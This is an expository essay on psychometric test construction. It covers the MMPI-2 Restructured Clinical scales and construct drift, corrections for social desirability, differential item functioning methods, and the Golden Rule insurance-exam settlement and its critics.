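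Factor analyses of the MMPI repeatedly find a large first factor of general distress, which plays much the same role among symptoms as *g* does among ability tests. The 1989 revision, the MMPI-2, kept this factor because its developers wanted existing research to remain applicable.

### Building the Restructured Clinical scales

Auke Tellegen of the University of Minnesota and his colleagues published their solution, the Restructured Clinical (RC) scales, in 2003. In *MMPI Clinical Scales Restructured*, a report in Psychiatric News, Tellegen says his first step was to extract "the general complaint or malaise factor", which he called demoralization. His team expected to find most of it in the Depression and Psychasthenia scales, so they pooled the items of those scales and used principal components analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, to pick the items that best represented it.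 With additions from the rest of the questionnaire, these became a 24-item Demoralization scale.

The team then analyzed each clinical scale's items together with the demoralization items and set aside those that grouped with demoralization. They chose one of the remaining groups as the scale's distinctive core, which involved some judgment. Simms, Casillas and colleagues (2005) explain in *Psychometric Evaluation of the Restructured Clinical Scales of the MMPI–2* that for Hysteria, Psychopathic Deviate and Paranoia, the largest remaining group repeated the core of another scale, so the team used the next one. For Paranoia, the group they passed over was about cynicism, which they had already made the core of Hysteria.

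Next they reduced each core to a short "seed" scale, using 56 items for the eight scales together. Finally they searched all 567 MMPI-2 items and added those that correlated strongly enough with one seed and weakly enough with all the others. The thresholds varied by scale, and they later made some adjustments by hand. The eight finished scales have 168 items in total, three times as many as the seeds, and no item appears on two scales. Fewer than half of the items come from the corresponding clinical scale.

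| Clinical scale | Restructured scale | Items | From the clinical scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypochondriasis | Somatic Complaints (RC1) | 27 | 20 |
| Depression | Low Positive Emotions (RC2) | 17 | 8 |
| Hysteria | Cynicism (RC3) | 15 | 5 |
| Psychopathic Deviate | Antisocial Behavior (RC4) | 22 | 9 |
| Paranoia | Ideas of Persecution (RC6) | 17 | 13 |
| Psychasthenia | Dysfunctional Negative Emotions (RC7) | 24 | 8 |
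| Schizophrenia | Aberrant Experiences (RC8) | 18 | 10 |
| Hypomania | Hypomanic Activation (RC9) | 28 | 8 |

### What the new scales gained

The restructured scales are more distinct from one another than the originals. In Nichols's patient data they correlate .46 on average, so a typical pair shares about 21% of its variance, compared with about 35% for the original scales. They are also more reliable for their length. Simms and colleagues report that in Tellegen's samples the median internal consistency ranged from .76 to .86 for the new scales and from .59 to .79 for the old ones. The new scores were also more stable when people retook the questionnaire about nine days later.

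Simms and colleagues published the first evaluation by researchers outside Tellegen's team, using data from 285 psychology clinic clients and 567 military veterans. The new scales had 60% fewer items than the clinical scales but were as internally consistent. They also correlated less with one another, had clearer relations with other measures of personality and psychopathology, and added somewhat more to prediction. The University of Minnesota Press, which publishes the test, paid for part of the study. This is a reason for some caution, because publishers' results for integrity tests have differed considerably from independent ones.

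The evidence on criterion validity depends on what counts as a fair criterion. Tellegen's team compared the two sets of scales on ratings of single symptoms, such as anxiousness or delusions. Nichols objects that a scale with one theme will nearly always predict a single symptom better than a scale that covers a whole syndrome, much as a block-design puzzle predicts spatial skill better than a full IQ score does. He wanted the scales compared on full psychiatric diagnoses. He had made the same point in 2004, and Simms and colleagues responded by including diagnoses from structured interviews with the veterans.

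Another of Nichols's objections is harder to dismiss. When choosing the final items for some scales, Tellegen's team looked at how items correlated with outside criteria. If the team later validated the scales against the same criteria, the results for Low Positive Emotions, Ideas of Persecution and Aberrant Experiences would be somewhat too favorable. Nichols's example of 410 male outpatients is less convincing. Among them, Antisocial Behavior predicted psychotic symptoms (.21) better than Ideas of Persecution (.16) or Aberrant Experiences (.15) did, but differences of about .05 in a sample of that size could easily be chance.

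### When the nuisance is part of the construct

Unhappiness is much of what depression is, so distress is part of what a depression scale should measure. Tellegen's marker for the unwanted factor, the Demoralization scale, also had an unusually large share of depression items. Nichols found that 11 of its 24 items also belong to the MMPI-2's separate Depression content scale, which covers only that theme. In two large factor analyses of the whole MMPI, only about 15% of the items on the first factor did. Using this marker to remove the unwanted factor from the original Depression scale was therefore likely to remove some depression content as well.

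The results suggest that it did. The restructured version, Low Positive Emotions, correlates .76 with the Depression content scale, slightly less than the original's .80. Demoralization, which Tellegen's team removed from the original, correlates .95 with it. Shared items inflate the .95, but in every sample with outside ratings of depression, Demoralization also predicted those ratings slightly better than Low Positive Emotions did.

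Clinicians still have this information, because they receive the Demoralization score alongside the others. The split also has theoretical support in the model of emotion behind the scales, which treats general unpleasant feeling as common to many disorders and a lack of positive emotion as more specific to depression. A clinician may therefore prefer the narrower score for telling depression from anxiety, but needs both scores to judge how depressed a patient is.

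For Psychasthenia, the same marker removed too little. The original scale correlates .95 with Welsh's Anxiety scale, an older marker of general distress, so a score uncorrelated with Welsh's scale could correlate at most √(1 − .95²), or about .31, with the original. The restructured scale correlates .89 with the original and .92 with Welsh's scale, so it still measures mostly distress.

Nichols also argues that the recruiting step reintroduced distress. On Low Positive Emotions, the four seed items as a group correlate .52 on average with various markers of distress, while the 13 recruited items correlate .71. Part of that increase, though probably not all of it, comes from length, because a sum of 13 items contains proportionally less random error than a sum of four and will correlate more strongly with almost anything.

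### Construct drift

Nichols coined the term "construct drift" for unplanned changes in a scale. Every item reflects several things besides the trait the test maker chose it for. Tellegen's team checked each recruit against its own seed and the other seeds, but not against influences that none of the seeds measured. Such influences largely cancel if they differ at random from item to item, but one that many recruits share accumulates, as social desirability does in the formula above. For example, twenty items that each correlate only .20 with hostility, and .15 with one another, give a total that correlates .46 with hostility.

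Hypomanic Activation is Nichols's clearest example. Its eight seed items cover familiar features of hypomania, such as racing thoughts, grandiosity and excitement. The 20 items added to these brought in a good deal of hostile content, and seven of the finished scale's 28 items also belong to a scale of aggressiveness. The original Hypomania scale shares only one item with the aggressiveness scale and a separate hostility scale combined. The original correlates .62 with the hostility scale, and the restructured version correlates .75. Nichols expects the new scale to miss mania in patients who are not hostile and to suggest it in hostile patients who are not manic. Both predictions are plausible, though he offers no diagnostic data to test them. He suggests that the problem could have been found by factoring the finished scales again to see whether the seed items still defined the main factor.

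Nichols's argument from the origin of the items is weaker. Of the 87 items that do not come from the corresponding clinical scale, 66 were already in the questionnaire when Hathaway and McKinley chose their items, and he doubts that items they passed over can represent the core of a syndrome. But they were looking for items that separated patients from healthy people, and items that measure general distress do that very well. They could have passed over items that reflect only the distinctive part of a disorder because those items measure little general distress, which is what made them useful to Tellegen.

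### The Hysteria scale

The original Hysteria scale has 60 items of two kinds. In some, people report physical symptoms, and in others they present themselves as well adjusted, sociable and trusting. Hathaway and McKinley combined the two because the patients they had studied had bodily complaints but denied any psychological trouble. Tellegen's team dropped the physical symptoms because the Somatic Complaints scale already covered them. They kept five items about trust in other people and reversed the scoring, so that a high score now means distrust. These five and ten other items became the Cynicism scale.

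The new Cynicism scale correlated −.42 with the original Hysteria scale among men in the general population and −.18 on average across Tellegen's samples. In Nichols's much larger set of patients, the correlation was .01. The reversed scoring explains the negative sign, but not why the correlations are so weak. Twelve of the new scale's 15 items already belonged to a content scale, also called Cynicism, with which it correlates .93. *The Deconstruction of the Hy Scale of MMPI–2* (Butcher, Cumella and colleagues, 2006) argues that the new scale fails to measure the expression of physical symptoms, which matters most when psychologists assess patients with chronic pain or injuries.

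Critics often cite Hysteria as the worst case of construct drift. Replacing the items did change what the scale measures, which is drift in the broad sense. Nichols himself attributes the change more to design, because Tellegen's team chose cynicism as the core and named the scale accordingly.

Tellegen and his colleagues replied to their critics that they had never meant to reproduce the mixed and overlapping content of the clinical scales. They intended each new scale to represent one distinctive component, and clinicians to interpret the scales together. This is a reasonable answer for Hysteria, because the old total was ambiguous. Simms and colleagues point out that a person could get a moderately high score from physical complaints alone, claims of good adjustment alone, or some of each. Separate scores for Somatic Complaints and Cynicism distinguish these people, and a high Somatic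 Complaints score with a low Cynicism score comes close to the original pattern. But a clinician who treats Cynicism as the replacement for Hysteria, and interprets it using decades of research on the old scale, will be badly misled.

The reply is less effective against the charge of redundancy. Somatic Complaints correlates .95 with an existing content scale for health concerns, and Aberrant Experiences correlates .92 with one for bizarre thinking. Clinicians could have gotten much of the gain in clarity from scales they already had. Nichols still considers Aberrant Experiences a real improvement, because Tellegen's team moved the paranoid items to another scale and left an unusually good set of items about hallucinations and other strange experiences.

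Despite the dispute, all nine new scales, including Demoralization, became part of a new 338-item version of the test, according to the University of Minnesota's *MMPI-2-RF Technical Manual* (2008). In *Empirical vs. factorial validity in personality inventories*, Parisien (2021) still objects that choosing items by theory and factor analysis contradicts the MMPI's founding strategy.

### A less drastic alternative

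Nichols shows that just deleting items could also have made the clinical scales more distinct. The right-hand column of the table below gives each set's average correlation with the original scales, which he treats as a measure of how much of the original constructs each set retains.

| Version of the clinical scales | Correlation with one another | Correlation with the originals |
|---|---|---|
| Original | .59 | 1.00 |
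| Without 37 items that mark general distress | .47 | .97 |
| Without 35 items used on three or more scales | .39 | .94 |
| Without both sets (62 items in all) | .32 | .88 |
| Without all 101 shared items | .29 | .74 |
| Restructured Clinical scales | .46 | .71 |

On these figures, deleting 62 items makes the scales more independent than restructuring did and loses less of the originals. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the restructured scales, though. A trimmed scale has to correlate highly with the original because it consists of the original's own items, and restructuring was partly meant to lower that correlation. If an original scale correlates .70 with general distress, a version with all the distress removed could correlate at most .71 with the original, even if nothing else had changed. Nichols doesn't report how well the trimmed scales predict symptoms or diagnoses, so they are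 promising but need testing.

### Subtracting the factor from the scores

A test maker can also keep the same items and adjust the scores. Nichols describes a 1968 method that uses a person's score on a distress marker to remove general distress from the clinical scales, and a commercial scoring service has used a similar method for decades. The scales keep their full range of content, but the adjusted scores are less reliable, as also happens when researchers subtract ability from emotional intelligence scores.

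Personnel psychologists have studied this approach most closely with social desirability. Ones, Viswesvaran and Reiss (1996), in *Role of social desirability in personality testing for personnel selection*, pooled earlier research and found that removing the effects of social desirability from Big Five scores did not reduce their validity for predicting job performance. Scores on desirability scales did not predict job performance, but they were related to real differences in emotional stability and conscientiousness.

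That relation makes sense because a calm, dependable person can honestly agree with many flattering statements, and someone who is exaggerating can agree with them too. A desirability scale gives both the same high score, so subtracting that score penalizes both.

The unchanged validity can't establish that the subtraction removed only noise. Suppose conscientiousness scores correlate .20 with job performance and .30 with desirability. If desirability is pure exaggeration, unrelated to performance, removing it raises the validity to .20 / √(1 − .30²), or about .21. If desirability relates to performance only through honest conscientiousness, removing it lowers the validity to .20 × √(1 − .30²), or about .19. Few studies of job performance could distinguish .19 from .21, so validity would look unchanged whether the subtraction had removed exaggeration or part of the trait.

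A criterion closer to the trait gives a more precise test. Leising, Locke and colleagues (2016) measured self-enhancement by comparing people's judgments of themselves with their judgments of others and others' judgments of them. This score was highly reliable and predicted people's ratings of their own intelligence just as well as their actual intelligence did. Even so, controlling for self-enhancement did not make the self-ratings more accurate. The largest expected gain was small anyway. If self-rated intelligence correlates .33 with tested intelligence, as in the meta-analysis that Anglim and colleagues cite, and .33 with a habit of self-enhancement that is unrelated to tested intelligence, controlling for the habit would raise the first correlation only to .35.

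Leising and colleagues also found that ordinary personality scales, such as a widely used measure of self-esteem, reflect self-enhancement at least as strongly as scales designed to detect it. A desirability score subtracted to correct personality scores is therefore no purer a marker of self-enhancement than the scores themselves.

Choosing the wrong interpretation does little harm when the overlap is small, as with desirability, but a great deal when it is large. The Psychasthenia scale correlates .95 with the distress marker. If distress is a real part of the disorder and predicts an outcome only through the disorder, subtracting the marker would leave less than a third of the scale's validity.

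## Differential item functioning and the effects of dropping flagged items

Test makers also drop items that show differential item functioning (DIF), which means that members of two groups have different chances of passing the item even after an analyst has matched them on the trait it should measure. Psychologists developed DIF analysis mainly to find questions that put a demographic or language group at a disadvantage, such as an arithmetic problem that is easier for people who know the rules of baseball. They did not develop it to remove *g* from personality or honesty tests, though an analyst could in principle use the same calculations to compare people of high and low ability.

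The definition also applies to items without right answers. Rebouças and Cheng (2019), in *Relationship between item characteristics and detection of Differential Item Functioning*, apply it to psychological traits as well as abilities. On a questionnaire, "passing" an item means giving the answer that counts toward the trait. Researchers have used DIF analysis on personality and emotional intelligence tests mostly to compare men and women, ethnic groups, or people who took the test in different languages. For example, the translated word for "assertive" may sound rude, so that equally assertive people agree with the item less often in that language. In 2000, Niels Waller and colleagues used the MMPI answers of Black and white young offenders to show that scales containing biased items do not necessarily give biased total scores.

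Personality items can also show DIF because people judge themselves against different groups, which rarely affects arithmetic items. People who read "I worry a lot" may decide what counts as a lot by comparing themselves with people like them. If women worry more than men on average, and everyone compares themselves with their own sex, a woman and a man who worry equally will answer differently. The item still ranks people correctly within each sex. Dropping it makes sense if the test has to compare men with women, but doesn't help a clinician who compares each patient with norms for their own sex.

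### The Mantel-Haenszel method

Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published the standard method in 1959 for studies of disease, where researchers need to compare groups while holding something else, such as age, constant. In testing, analysts instead hold constant a matching score, usually the total score on the test. They sort everyone into bands by this score and, within each band, compare a reference group (often the majority) with the focal group, for which the test may be unfair.

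In this invented example, each group has 100 people in each of two bands.

| Score band | Reference, pass | Reference, fail | Focal, pass | Focal, fail | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 60 | 25 | 75 | 2.00 |
| High | 80 | 20 | 67 | 33 | 1.97 |

The odds of passing are the number who pass divided by the number who fail. In the low band they are 40/60 for the reference group and 25/75 for the focal group, so the reference group's odds are twice as high. To combine the bands, let *A* and *B* be the numbers in the reference group who pass and fail, *C* and *D* the same numbers for the focal group, and *N* everyone in the band. The common odds ratio is

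$$\alpha=\frac{\sum AD/N}{\sum BC/N}=\frac{15.0+13.2}{7.5+6.7}\approx 1.99$$

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which produces the Graduate Record Examination, converts this ratio to its own scale by multiplying the ratio's natural logarithm by −2.35, which gives −1.61 here. The minus sign means that the item is harder for the focal group than for reference group members with similar scores.

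ETS sorts items into three categories. Category A (negligible) is for items whose DIF value is below 1 in absolute value or not significantly different from zero. Category C (large) is for items whose absolute value is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1. All other items are in category B. One unit on this scale is about 0.43 in log-odds, which *An Adjustment for Sample Size in DIF Analysis* gives as the threshold for category B.

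To classify the example, the analyst needs a standard error. With $R=AD/N$, $S=BC/N$, $P=(A+D)/N$ and $Q=(B+C)/N$ in each band, the variance of the log odds ratio is

$$\frac{\sum PR}{2(\sum R)^2}+\frac{\sum (PS+QR)}{2\sum R\sum S}+\frac{\sum QS}{2(\sum S)^2}\approx .010+.025+.015=.050$$

The square root is about .22, and multiplying by 2.35 gives a standard error of .53 on the ETS scale. The item's value is about three standard errors from zero, so it isn't in category A. Its absolute value is above 1.5 but exceeds 1 by only .61, or 1.2 standard errors, which is not significant, so the item is in category B. With slightly more than twice as many people and the same pass rates, it would be in category C, so an item's category depends partly on how many people took the test. *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) re-examined the flagging rules and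 ETS's minimum sample sizes for this kind of analysis.

Matching distinguishes DIF from an ordinary difference in pass rates. For example, both groups might pass an item at the same rates within each band, 40% in the low band and 80% in the high band. If half of the reference group but three quarters of the focal group are in the low band, the overall pass rates are 60% for the reference group and 50% for the focal group, a 10-point gap even though the item has no DIF.

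### Alternatives and purification

The Mantel-Haenszel method assumes that an item favors the same group at every score. Suppose the high band in the example were reversed, so that 67 of the reference group and 80 of the focal group passed. The odds ratio would be about 0.51 in that band and 2.00 in the other, and the common odds ratio would be 1.05. The item would look harmless even though it favors the focal group in the high band and the reference group in the other.

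Logistic regression can detect this pattern. It predicts the probability *p* of passing from the matching score *X* and group membership *G* (0 for reference, 1 for focal):

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=b_0+b_1X+b_2G+b_3XG$$

If $b_2$ differs from zero and $b_3$ does not, the item favors one group by the same amount at every score, which psychologists call uniform DIF. In the original example, $b_2$ would be about −.69 and $b_3$ almost zero. If $b_3$ clearly differs from zero, the advantage changes with the score. Because tiny differences become statistically significant in very large samples, analysts usually also require a minimum effect size before they flag an item.

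Analysts can also use item response theory, as Fiori and colleagues did with the MSCEIT, to match people on an estimate of the trait instead of the observed score. They fit a separate curve for each group, then compare the curves' positions (difficulty) and slopes (how sharply the item separates people). Before comparing the curves, they must put them on a common scale using anchor items, which they assume to be free of DIF.

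All these methods match people on a score that may include biased items. French and Maller (2007), in *Iterative Purification and Effect Size Use with Logistic Regression*, studied the usual remedy, purification. The analyst flags items using the full score, removes them from the matching score, and runs the analysis again, often repeating this until the flagged items stop changing. This works well if only a few items are biased, but if most are biased in the same direction, the first round may flag the fair items because they are the exceptions.

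### Where DIF comes from

Terry Ackerman in 1992, and Robin Shealy and William Stout in 1993, explained DIF as the result of an item measuring a second trait. For example, a wordy arithmetic problem measures reading as well as arithmetic. If two groups are equally skilled at arithmetic but one reads less well, the problem will be harder for that group.

Call the target trait θ and the second trait η. If both have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of ρ within each group, then reference and focal group members with the same θ differ on η by an average of

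$$(\mu_{\eta R}-\mu_{\eta F})-\rho(\mu_{\theta R}-\mu_{\theta F})$$

where the μ terms are the group averages. The more strongly the item depends on η, the more DIF this difference produces. If the groups are equal in arithmetic but half a standard deviation apart in reading, the difference is .5 and the item favors the better readers. Now let the groups be a full standard deviation apart in arithmetic and half a standard deviation apart in reading, with a correlation of .5 between the two skills. The difference is .5 − .5 × 1 = 0. The item depends on reading exactly as much as before but shows no DIF.

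An item may measure a second trait without showing DIF, because DIF appears only when matched groups differ on that trait. An item that does show DIF may still be fair. For example, reading may belong in the test if the job requires people to work from written instructions.

An analyst could use this account to look for *g* in a test of something else, such as honesty, by comparing people with high and low ability scores after matching them on honesty. Honesty and ability are nearly uncorrelated, so the formula reduces to the ability gap between the groups, and any item that depends on ability should show DIF. But the analyst needs an honesty score that does not depend on ability.

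### What the matching score hides

Shapiro, Slutsky and Watt (1989), in *Minimizing Unnecessary Racial Differences in Occupational Testing*, illustrate the difficulty with a simple case. Suppose every item on a test is biased by 10% against one group. An analyst who matches on total score will compare members of that group with people outside it who know 10% less. The two will do equally well on every item, so the analysis will flag nothing.

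The same thing happens with ability. In a hypothetical long test of social judgment, the log odds of passing each item rise by 1 for every standard deviation of social judgment and by 0.8 for every standard deviation of ability. Two groups are equal in social judgment but one standard deviation apart in ability. Since every item depends on the same mixture of the two, people with equal total scores have equal chances on every item, and all the odds ratios are 1. Yet the less able group scores about 0.6 standard deviations lower, entirely because of ability.

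The problem is worse if the test gains an item that measures only social judgment, because the analysis can flag that item. Among people with the same total score, members of the less able group have better social judgment on average, which is how they reached that total. They will therefore pass the new item more often, giving it a DIF value of about 1.1 on the ETS scale, enough for category B in a large sample. A test maker who dropped it would lose the only item that does not load on ability. Purification would not help, because it starts from the same total score.

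DIF analysis can find items that load on an unwanted factor more or less than the rest of the test does, but it cannot measure how much the whole test loads on that factor. This limit also applies to AI benchmarks on which every item draws on general capability.

Ordinary item selection can add to the problem. Test makers generally prefer items that correlate strongly with the total score. Shapiro and colleagues point out that if 20 of 100 items share a bias, those 20 will tend to have the highest correlations, because the total reflects both the trait and the bias. If every item correlates .40 with the trait and the biased ones also correlate .30 with an unrelated influence, the biased items correlate about .45 with the total and the others .41. A test maker who keeps the most highly correlated items in each new edition will gradually fill the test with biased ones.

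*Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a study from the testing organization ACT, found that items that separated high and low scorers sharply were more likely to favor white examinees, while items that did so weakly were more likely to favor minority examinees. This fits the argument above. In simulations, items were falsely flagged at the expected rate regardless of how sharply they separated scorers, so the pattern is probably not just an artifact of the method. But it doesn't show that the sharper items were unfair, since they may have measured something the test was right to include.

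The solution is to match people on something better than the total score. Shealy and Stout's procedure, SIBTEST, matches on a "valid subtest" of items that the analyst has reason to think measure only the target trait. Such items are hard to find. *Analytic Selection of a Valid Subtest for DIF Analysis* found ATFIND, a tool for choosing the subtest, less than effective when the DIF items came from a model with only one trait. Shapiro and colleagues add that if test makers had an outside measure known to be valid and unbiased, they would probably already have used it to validate the test.

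### The Golden Rule settlement

Before ETS used DIF analysis on insurance licensing tests, it agreed to a cruder rule to end a lawsuit. Illinois began giving an ETS examination to would-be insurance agents in 1975. In 1976 the Golden Rule Insurance Company and five people who had failed, three of them Black, sued ETS and the state's insurance department, arguing that the test was racially biased and had too little to do with the job. According to *Conceptualizations of test bias and adverse impact* (Tesh, 1990), the company claimed that only about 31% passed the new test at first, compared with 60% to 70% on the old one. ETS soon made changes that raised the overall pass rate above 70%, but neither ETS nor the state was collecting results by race.

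The parties settled in November 1984, and ETS admitted no wrongdoing. Education Week (1984) reported that the agreement would not change the examination's content or make it less difficult. It instead changed how ETS chose questions within each content area. ETS had to sort them into two types:

- Type I questions had correct-answer rates of at least 40% among Black examinees, white examinees and all examinees together, and the Black and white rates differed by no more than 15 percentage points.
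- Type II questions failed either condition.

ETS had to use Type I questions first, starting with those that showed the smallest racial differences, and could use Type II questions only when the Type I questions ran out. Both thresholds allowed for sampling error. Shapiro and colleagues calculate that with 1,000 examinees, a tenth of them Black, a question with an observed difference of up to about 20 points could still qualify. The direction of the difference didn't matter, so a question that favored white examinees by 5 points came before one that favored Black examinees by 10. ETS also had to publish results by race each year.

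The first such report showed the gap in pass rates that had concerned the plaintiffs. In 1985, before the new tests came into use, 83% of white examinees and 59% of Black examinees passed the life insurance examination, and 74% and 41% passed the accident and health examination.

The Golden Rule procedure compares raw pass rates without matching people on anything. The item in the Mantel-Haenszel example has overall pass rates of 60% and 46%, so it would count as Type I, although ETS's later method puts it in category B. An item with no DIF would count as Type II if the groups differed enough in what they had learned.

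### The case against the rule

In *Implications of the Golden Rule Settlement for Test Construction*, Linn and Drasgow (1987) applied the procedure to questions from the Scholastic Aptitude Test (SAT), the American college admissions test. They concluded that it was ineffective at finding biased items and could undermine reliability and validity. Tesh reports that only 25 of the 85 verbal questions they examined qualified as Type I.

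Linn and Drasgow argued that the rule favors items that discriminate poorly, meaning they do little to separate people who know the material from people who don't. For example, suppose two groups really differ by one standard deviation in the knowledge a test measures, and an unbiased item has medium difficulty. If the underlying skill needed for the item correlates .60 with that knowledge within each group, the pass rates will differ by about 24 points, and the rule will reject the item. If the correlation is only .30, the pass rates will differ by about 12 points, and the rule will keep the item even though it discriminates less well.

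Very easy and very hard items also have small gaps, since nearly everyone passes or fails them. Tesh describes studies in which Marco found that the largest racial differences were on SAT items of middle difficulty for Black examinees. These items also tend to contribute most to reliability. Because the rule excludes hard items as well, it can remove many questions on which the groups performed similarly. Linn and Drasgow warned that the average gap could therefore widen, and it did in some of the versions Marco tested.

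ETS researchers Hackett, Holland and colleagues (1987) tried to build tests with small racial gaps. In *Test Construction Manipulating Score Differences Between Black and White Examinees*, they produced experimental versions of two graduate admissions item types and gave them to random samples of examinees alongside ordinary versions. According to Tesh, reliability fell from .77 to .71 for one item type and from .69 to .58 for the other. The new versions correlated slightly more strongly with undergraduate grades (.21 and .27, against .18 and .25), but this result is too uncertain to count for or against the method because many examinees had not reported their grades and only 64 Black examinees took the altered tests.

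### The defense, and why ETS disowned the settlement

Shapiro had been Golden Rule's consultant in the case, and Slutsky and Watt were partners in the law firm that represented it. They deny that the settlement assumed that racial gaps prove bias. They argue that if two questions cover the same topic equally well, fairness requires using the one with the smaller racial difference, whatever the cause. They also object that Linn and Drasgow assumed a real difference in knowledge that nobody could demonstrate.

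The principle is reasonable, but the settlement did not require the questions to be equal in quality. It matched them by topic and ranked them by the size of the racial difference, even when a lower-ranked question was a much better measure. The psychologist Lloyd Bond, writing from what he called a minority perspective, proposed a version that avoids this problem. Tesh reports that Bond opposed the fixed cutoffs but thought test makers could consider group differences when choosing between questions whose correlations with the total score or an outside criterion were essentially equal.

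The defenders' best evidence comes from the Illinois tests. In their figures for the general part of the life insurance examination in 1986, the average gap between Black and white correct-answer rates was about 10.7 points on six older forms and 8.9 points on three forms built under the settlement. The items' correlations with the total score hardly changed. Between 1985 and 1987, the pass rate for Black examinees rose significantly after allowing for education, while the rate for white examinees did not change significantly. Different people took the tests in the two years, so better preparation could explain part of the improvement. On the other hand, Shapiro and colleagues say that ETS put its usual requirements for difficulty and question format ahead of the racial criterion, which would have weakened the rule's effect.

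Gregory Anrig, the president of ETS, said in January 1987 that he had been wrong to approve the settlement. He had meant it to apply to two insurance tests in one state, but by then campaigners and legislators were trying to extend the idea. Bills in California, New York, Wisconsin, Massachusetts and Texas proposed similar requirements, some for admissions tests. A settlement over Alabama's teacher tests gave preference to questions with a gap of no more than 5 points. Anrig objected that the procedure wrongly attributed group differences mainly to bias. He also said that it was cumbersome and apparently had not narrowed the gap in Illinois. The claim about the gap is hard to reconcile with the figures Shapiro and colleagues took from ETS's own reports.

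ETS began using DIF analysis in 1987 on teacher tests and on insurance tests in other states. Shapiro and colleagues considered this a step backward because of the problem with the matching score, and because reviewers would still have to judge whether a flagged question was unfair. Both objections are sound, and matching on a flawed total can hide bias that the items share. But they don't justify the raw comparison, which confuses bias with differences in knowledge because it doesn't match test takers at all.

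Supporters still saw the settlement as a success. FairTest's *Ten Years of Progress Toward Assessment Reform* (1995) said the settlement had made the exam "fairer, not easier". But ThinkAdvisor's *group criticizes agent licensing programs* (2009) reported that an advocacy group's survey still found double-digit racial differences in pass rates on state life insurance exams.

### A test of the rule on school examinations

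Tesh examined how the Golden Rule procedure affects a test's quality, using the answers of 1,807 Georgia students who had taken reading and mathematics tests in eighth grade and again in tenth grade. For each eighth-grade test, Tesh created two shorter versions containing only Type I items. The lenient version allowed for sampling error, as the settlement did, and the strict version applied the cutoffs exactly. The figures in brackets are estimates of the results if the shorter versions had been as long as the original.

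| Eighth-grade test | Items kept | Black–white gap, percentage points | Reliability | Correlation with tenth-grade test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, original | 122 | 10.5 | .95 | .78 |
| Reading, lenient | 108 | 8.9 | .94 (.94) | .76 (.76) |
| Reading, strict | 93 | 7.7 | .93 (.95) | .73 (.74) |
| Mathematics, original | 127 | 14.7 | .95 | .87 |
| Mathematics, lenient | 86 | 10.2 | .90 (.93) | .81 (.82) |
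| Mathematics, strict | 61 | 7.7 | .85 (.92) | .75 (.78) |

The gaps narrowed, contrary to Linn and Drasgow's warning, probably because the Georgia tests were much easier than the SAT. Hardly any of the Georgia items had correct-answer rates below 40%, so the rule removed few hard items with small gaps. The tests became less reliable mostly because they were shorter, but shortening does not explain most of the loss of predictive power in mathematics, where the correlation fell from .87 to .78 even after the correction for length.

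The narrowing in percentage points also overstates the change, because the remaining items were easier and everyone's scores bunched near the top. The strict version cut the mathematics gap by 48% when measured in percentage points. Judging from the standard errors Tesh reports for each group's average, the cut was between 34% and 40% when measured in standard deviations. The second figure is the relevant one for an employer or college that selects the highest scorers, because selection depends on how far apart the groups are relative to the spread of scores.

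Tesh's result for predictive power is harder to interpret because the outcome was another school test. If the eighth-grade and tenth-grade tests shared the same bias, removing it from one would lower their correlation, just as removing real knowledge would. Tesh also applied the rule to both tests. In mathematics, the two shortened tests correlated more strongly than the originals for both racial groups, after adjustment for length, but in reading they correlated less strongly. School grades or later job performance would be better outcomes if they were not biased in the same way.

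### Dropping items that DIF analysis flags

The Golden Rule procedure removed up to half the items on a test. DIF analysis usually flags far fewer, so the effects of dropping them should be smaller. If four items on a 40-item test with a standard deviation of 8 points were as biased as the one in the Mantel-Haenszel example, each would add about 0.14 of a point to the gap between the groups. Dropping all four would narrow the gap by about 0.56 of a point, or .07 of a standard deviation. A reliability of .90 would fall to about .89, and a correlation of .50 with an outcome would fall by less than .01.

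The effect on the gap may be smaller still, because flagged items don't all favor the same group. *Differential Item Functioning*, a textbook chapter, notes that DIF in opposite directions can partly or fully cancel in the total score, while DIF in the same direction accumulates. A test maker who drops only the items that favor one group could undo this cancellation.

If an analyst tests 100 fair items for DIF at the usual 5% significance level, about five will be flagged by chance. The ACT study warns that when only about 5% of items are flagged, a sizable share of the flags could be false. A stricter threshold would reduce false flags but miss more items with real DIF, so ACT supports having people review flagged items before removing them.

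Even a correctly flagged item may be worth keeping for prediction. Huysamen explains in a review for South African test developers that DIF analysis does not consider how a test relates to outcomes, so dropping flagged items does not necessarily improve predictive validity or reduce predictive bias. For example, an arithmetic problem that also measures reading will show DIF between native speakers and recent immigrants. Its DIF value would be the same whether or not the job requires reading, but dropping the problem helps if the job requires only arithmetic and removes something that helps predict performance if the job requires both skills.

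Roznowski and Reith (1999), in *Examining the Measurement Quality of Tests Containing Differentially Functioning Items*, built several sets of items, some with DIF and some without, and compared how well the resulting scores measured the trait and predicted other variables. Comparing scores in this way is more informative than counting the items a test maker has removed, because people will use the scores.

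Conversely, good predictive validity doesn't prove that a test is unbiased. *Biased test items and differential validity* modeled a majority and a minority group with identical ability who took a profoundly biased test. The test's correlation with the outcome differed only slightly between the groups, and a standard study would have detected the difference barely more often than its false-positive rate. Subtracting five points from everyone in a group, for example, doesn't change how their scores compare with one another, so the correlation stays the same.

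To find that kind of bias, researchers have to compare the performance the test predicts for each group with the group's actual performance. When Tesh did this with the original Georgia tests, a single prediction formula mostly overestimated Black students' tenth-grade scores, whereas bias against them would usually produce underestimates. But bias in the tenth-grade test could have hidden bias in the eighth-grade test.

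### Varied items whose influences cancel

The psychologist Lloyd Humphreys thought it was futile to look for pure items. As with the MMPI, unwanted influences largely cancel in a total score if they differ from item to item. Humphreys wanted test makers to deliberately vary the content and format of items so that these influences would cancel.

The arithmetic is in his favor. Consider 20 items that each load .40 on the target trait and .40 on an unrelated nuisance factor.

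| Nuisance factors | Share of total-score variance from the target trait |
|---|---|
| One, shared by all 20 items | 45% |
| Four, each shared by five items | 68% |
| Twenty, one for each item | 79% |

The items are equally impure in every row, and only the variety of impurities changes. A test maker who drops every item with a noticeable second influence may be left with a narrow set of similar items. Those items can share an influence that no analysis based on their own total will detect. They may also measure only part of the trait, which would be another case of construct drift.

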